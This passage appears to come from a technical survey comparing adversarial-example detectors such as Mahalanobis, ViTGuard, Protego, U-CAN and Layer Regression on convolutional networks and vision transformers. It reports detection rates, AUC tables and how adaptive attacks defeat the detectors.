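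They left out NIC, which checks each layer's activations and how the predicted label changes between neighbouring layers. They argue that it can't work on a transformer, which doesn't consist of convolutional layers each followed by an activation function. This seems too strong, because one of the attacks they tested gets a label from every transformer block by attaching the classifier's final part to it, which is close to what NIC needs. A designer could probably build a version of NIC for transformers, but would have to decide which tokens to use and how to summarise them.

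*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compares the Mahalanobis detector on both kinds of network. The attack changes an image so much that people can no longer recognise it, but the classifier still gives the original, correct label, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The table shows the share of these images that the detector flagged on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%, by the L2 size of the change.

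| Size of the change | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 is a detection rate, not an AUC, so it is well above chance at this threshold. Borji fitted the detector separately to each network, so incompatible input doesn't explain the gap. The transformer was small and trained from scratch, and it labelled 83.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.5% for the ResNet-18. Either the architecture or the weaker training could account for the difference. Borji reports that the detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images on the ResNet-18, but gives no matching figure for the transformer.

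The ResNet-18's advantage disappeared when the attacker knew about the detector. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight of 0.001 lowered detection from 100% to 0% on the ResNet-18 and from 43% to 0% on the transformer. All the images kept their labels.

Refitting such a detector also requires a new threshold, set on clean images not used in the fit. Borji fitted a version with a separate covariance matrix for each label and set its threshold on the same images. It seemed to withstand the adaptive attack, but it flagged 77% of new clean images. With a properly set threshold, it caught none of the attacked images.

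### Detectors designed for transformers

ViTGuard, the detector by Sun and colleagues, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides random patches of a picture and fills them in from the rest. They trained it only on clean images. By default it replaces half the patches, which removes part of an attacker's changes. The classifier then processes both the original x and the rebuilt picture x̂, and the detector compares them at one block l:

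d_attn = ‖a_l(x) − a_l(x̂)‖₂, d_cls = ‖c_l(x) − c_l(x̂)‖₂.

Here c_l is the CLS token at block l, and a_l measures how much information that token has received from each patch, directly or through earlier blocks. To compute a_l, the detector averages each block's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplies the results across blocks. The identity matrix is included because each block also passes tokens on unchanged. A large distance suggests an attack.

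Both scores depend on which block the designer picks. Sun and colleagues chose the block with the best AUC against FGSM, which was the last block for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the second for Tiny-ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner's attack was also easiest to detect at the second block on Tiny-ImageNet, while other attacks were easiest to detect at other blocks. Because they used FGSM examples to choose the block, ViTGuard is not strictly a clean-data detector, even though its autoencoder never trains on attacks.

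The detector transfers better to some transformers than to others. The table shows AUCs on Tiny-ImageNet for ViT-16 and two variants. CaiT adds the CLS token only in its later layers. SGM is an attack made against a ResNet.

| Attack | Attention: ViT-16 | Attention: DeiT | Attention: CaiT | CLS: ViT-16 | CLS: DeiT | CLS: CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
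| Carlini and Wagner | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SGM | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The attention score performs 20 to 30 points worse on CaiT than on ViT-16, while the CLS score mostly keeps its performance. Neither score can run on Swin, another popular transformer, without changes, because Swin has no CLS token. Sun and colleagues leave those changes to future work.

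ViTGuard was also tested against an attacker who knows the detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, 24.3% of these attacks got past ViTGuard on CIFAR-100 and 11.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. However, the attack fooled the classifier itself only 55.8% and 42.4% of the time, respectively. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack fooled the same kind of classifier almost every time, so the adaptive version was probably badly optimised. ViTGuard's random masking makes such an attack harder, but an attacker could average over many masks, as others did with dropout and random noise.

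*Protego* (2025) presents another detector for transformers, trained on the token that the transformer uses for its prediction. The rationale is that attacked images draw attention to different regions than clean ones do. The paper reports AUCs above 0.95 for six attacks on three pre-trained transformers.

### What "works with any architecture" means

Claims that a detector works with any architecture usually mean that a designer can rebuild it for each new network, not that a trained detector will work on a different one. For example, U-CAN, from *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), attaches auxiliary networks to the classifier's layers and trains them on clean images to move the features of different labels further apart. The Deep k-Nearest Neighbours method then looks for neighbours among these features instead of the raw activations. The paper reports that, in tests on ResNet-50, VGG-16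 and a vision transformer, U-CAN outperformed other clean-data detectors on average against most attacks, though an average over networks can hide a weak result on one of them. Adapting U-CAN to a new classifier requires new auxiliary networks and clean images, but no adversarial examples.

Layer Regression, which predicts deep activations from earlier ones, has been tested more broadly than most detectors. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested it on three convolutional networks and three transformers for images, one of each for video, and a speech model. They trained a new predictor for every network, and on DeiT the AUC depended heavily on which layers the predictor used as input. The tests show that the method can work on many architectures once suitable layers are found, but finding them may require adversarial examples from the new network.

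*A Few Large Shifts*, by Yun and colleagues, tests its detector only on convolutional networks, such as ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121. Recovery Testing relies on late layers having discarded detail from earlier ones, and convolutional classifiers shrink the image several times between input and output. A standard vision transformer keeps the same number of tokens of the same size in every block, so its last block may retain more of that detail. If so, the recovery network could rebuild an attacked image's early activations with less error. Nobody has shown this, but the results on ResNets don't rule it out.

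Differences between convolutional networks can also affect detection. Wójcik's autoencoders, trained only on clean data, detected PGD much better on a DenseNet than on a ResNet-34. USAD, which tests images in batches and needs only clean activations from a new network, also did better with activations from some networks than from others.

Detectors that ignore activations avoid the problem of incompatible input, but their performance can still depend on the network. Feature squeezing uses only the classifier's output, yet Sun and colleagues measured its AUC for FGSM on CIFAR-10 as 0.55 with ViT-16 and 0.81 with ViT-32, which differs mainly in using larger patches.

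Detectors that examine only the pixels depend least on the network. One such method in the same tests is trained on adversarial examples and uses statistics of local brightness and contrast. Its AUC against PGD was 0.98 with ViT-16 and 0.97 with ViT-32, but only 0.69 and 0.74 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and about 0.55 against Patch-Fool with both networks.

Han's prediction inconsistency detector needs only the classifier's label, which it compares with a second model's. An operator can replace the classifier without retraining anything, but may have to replace the second model too, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar networks. Suppose the second model is a vision transformer and the operator replaces a convolutional classifier with a similar transformer. The two may then make the same mistakes on adversarial examples. Testing on clean images would not reveal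 the problem, because the two models would still agree on them.
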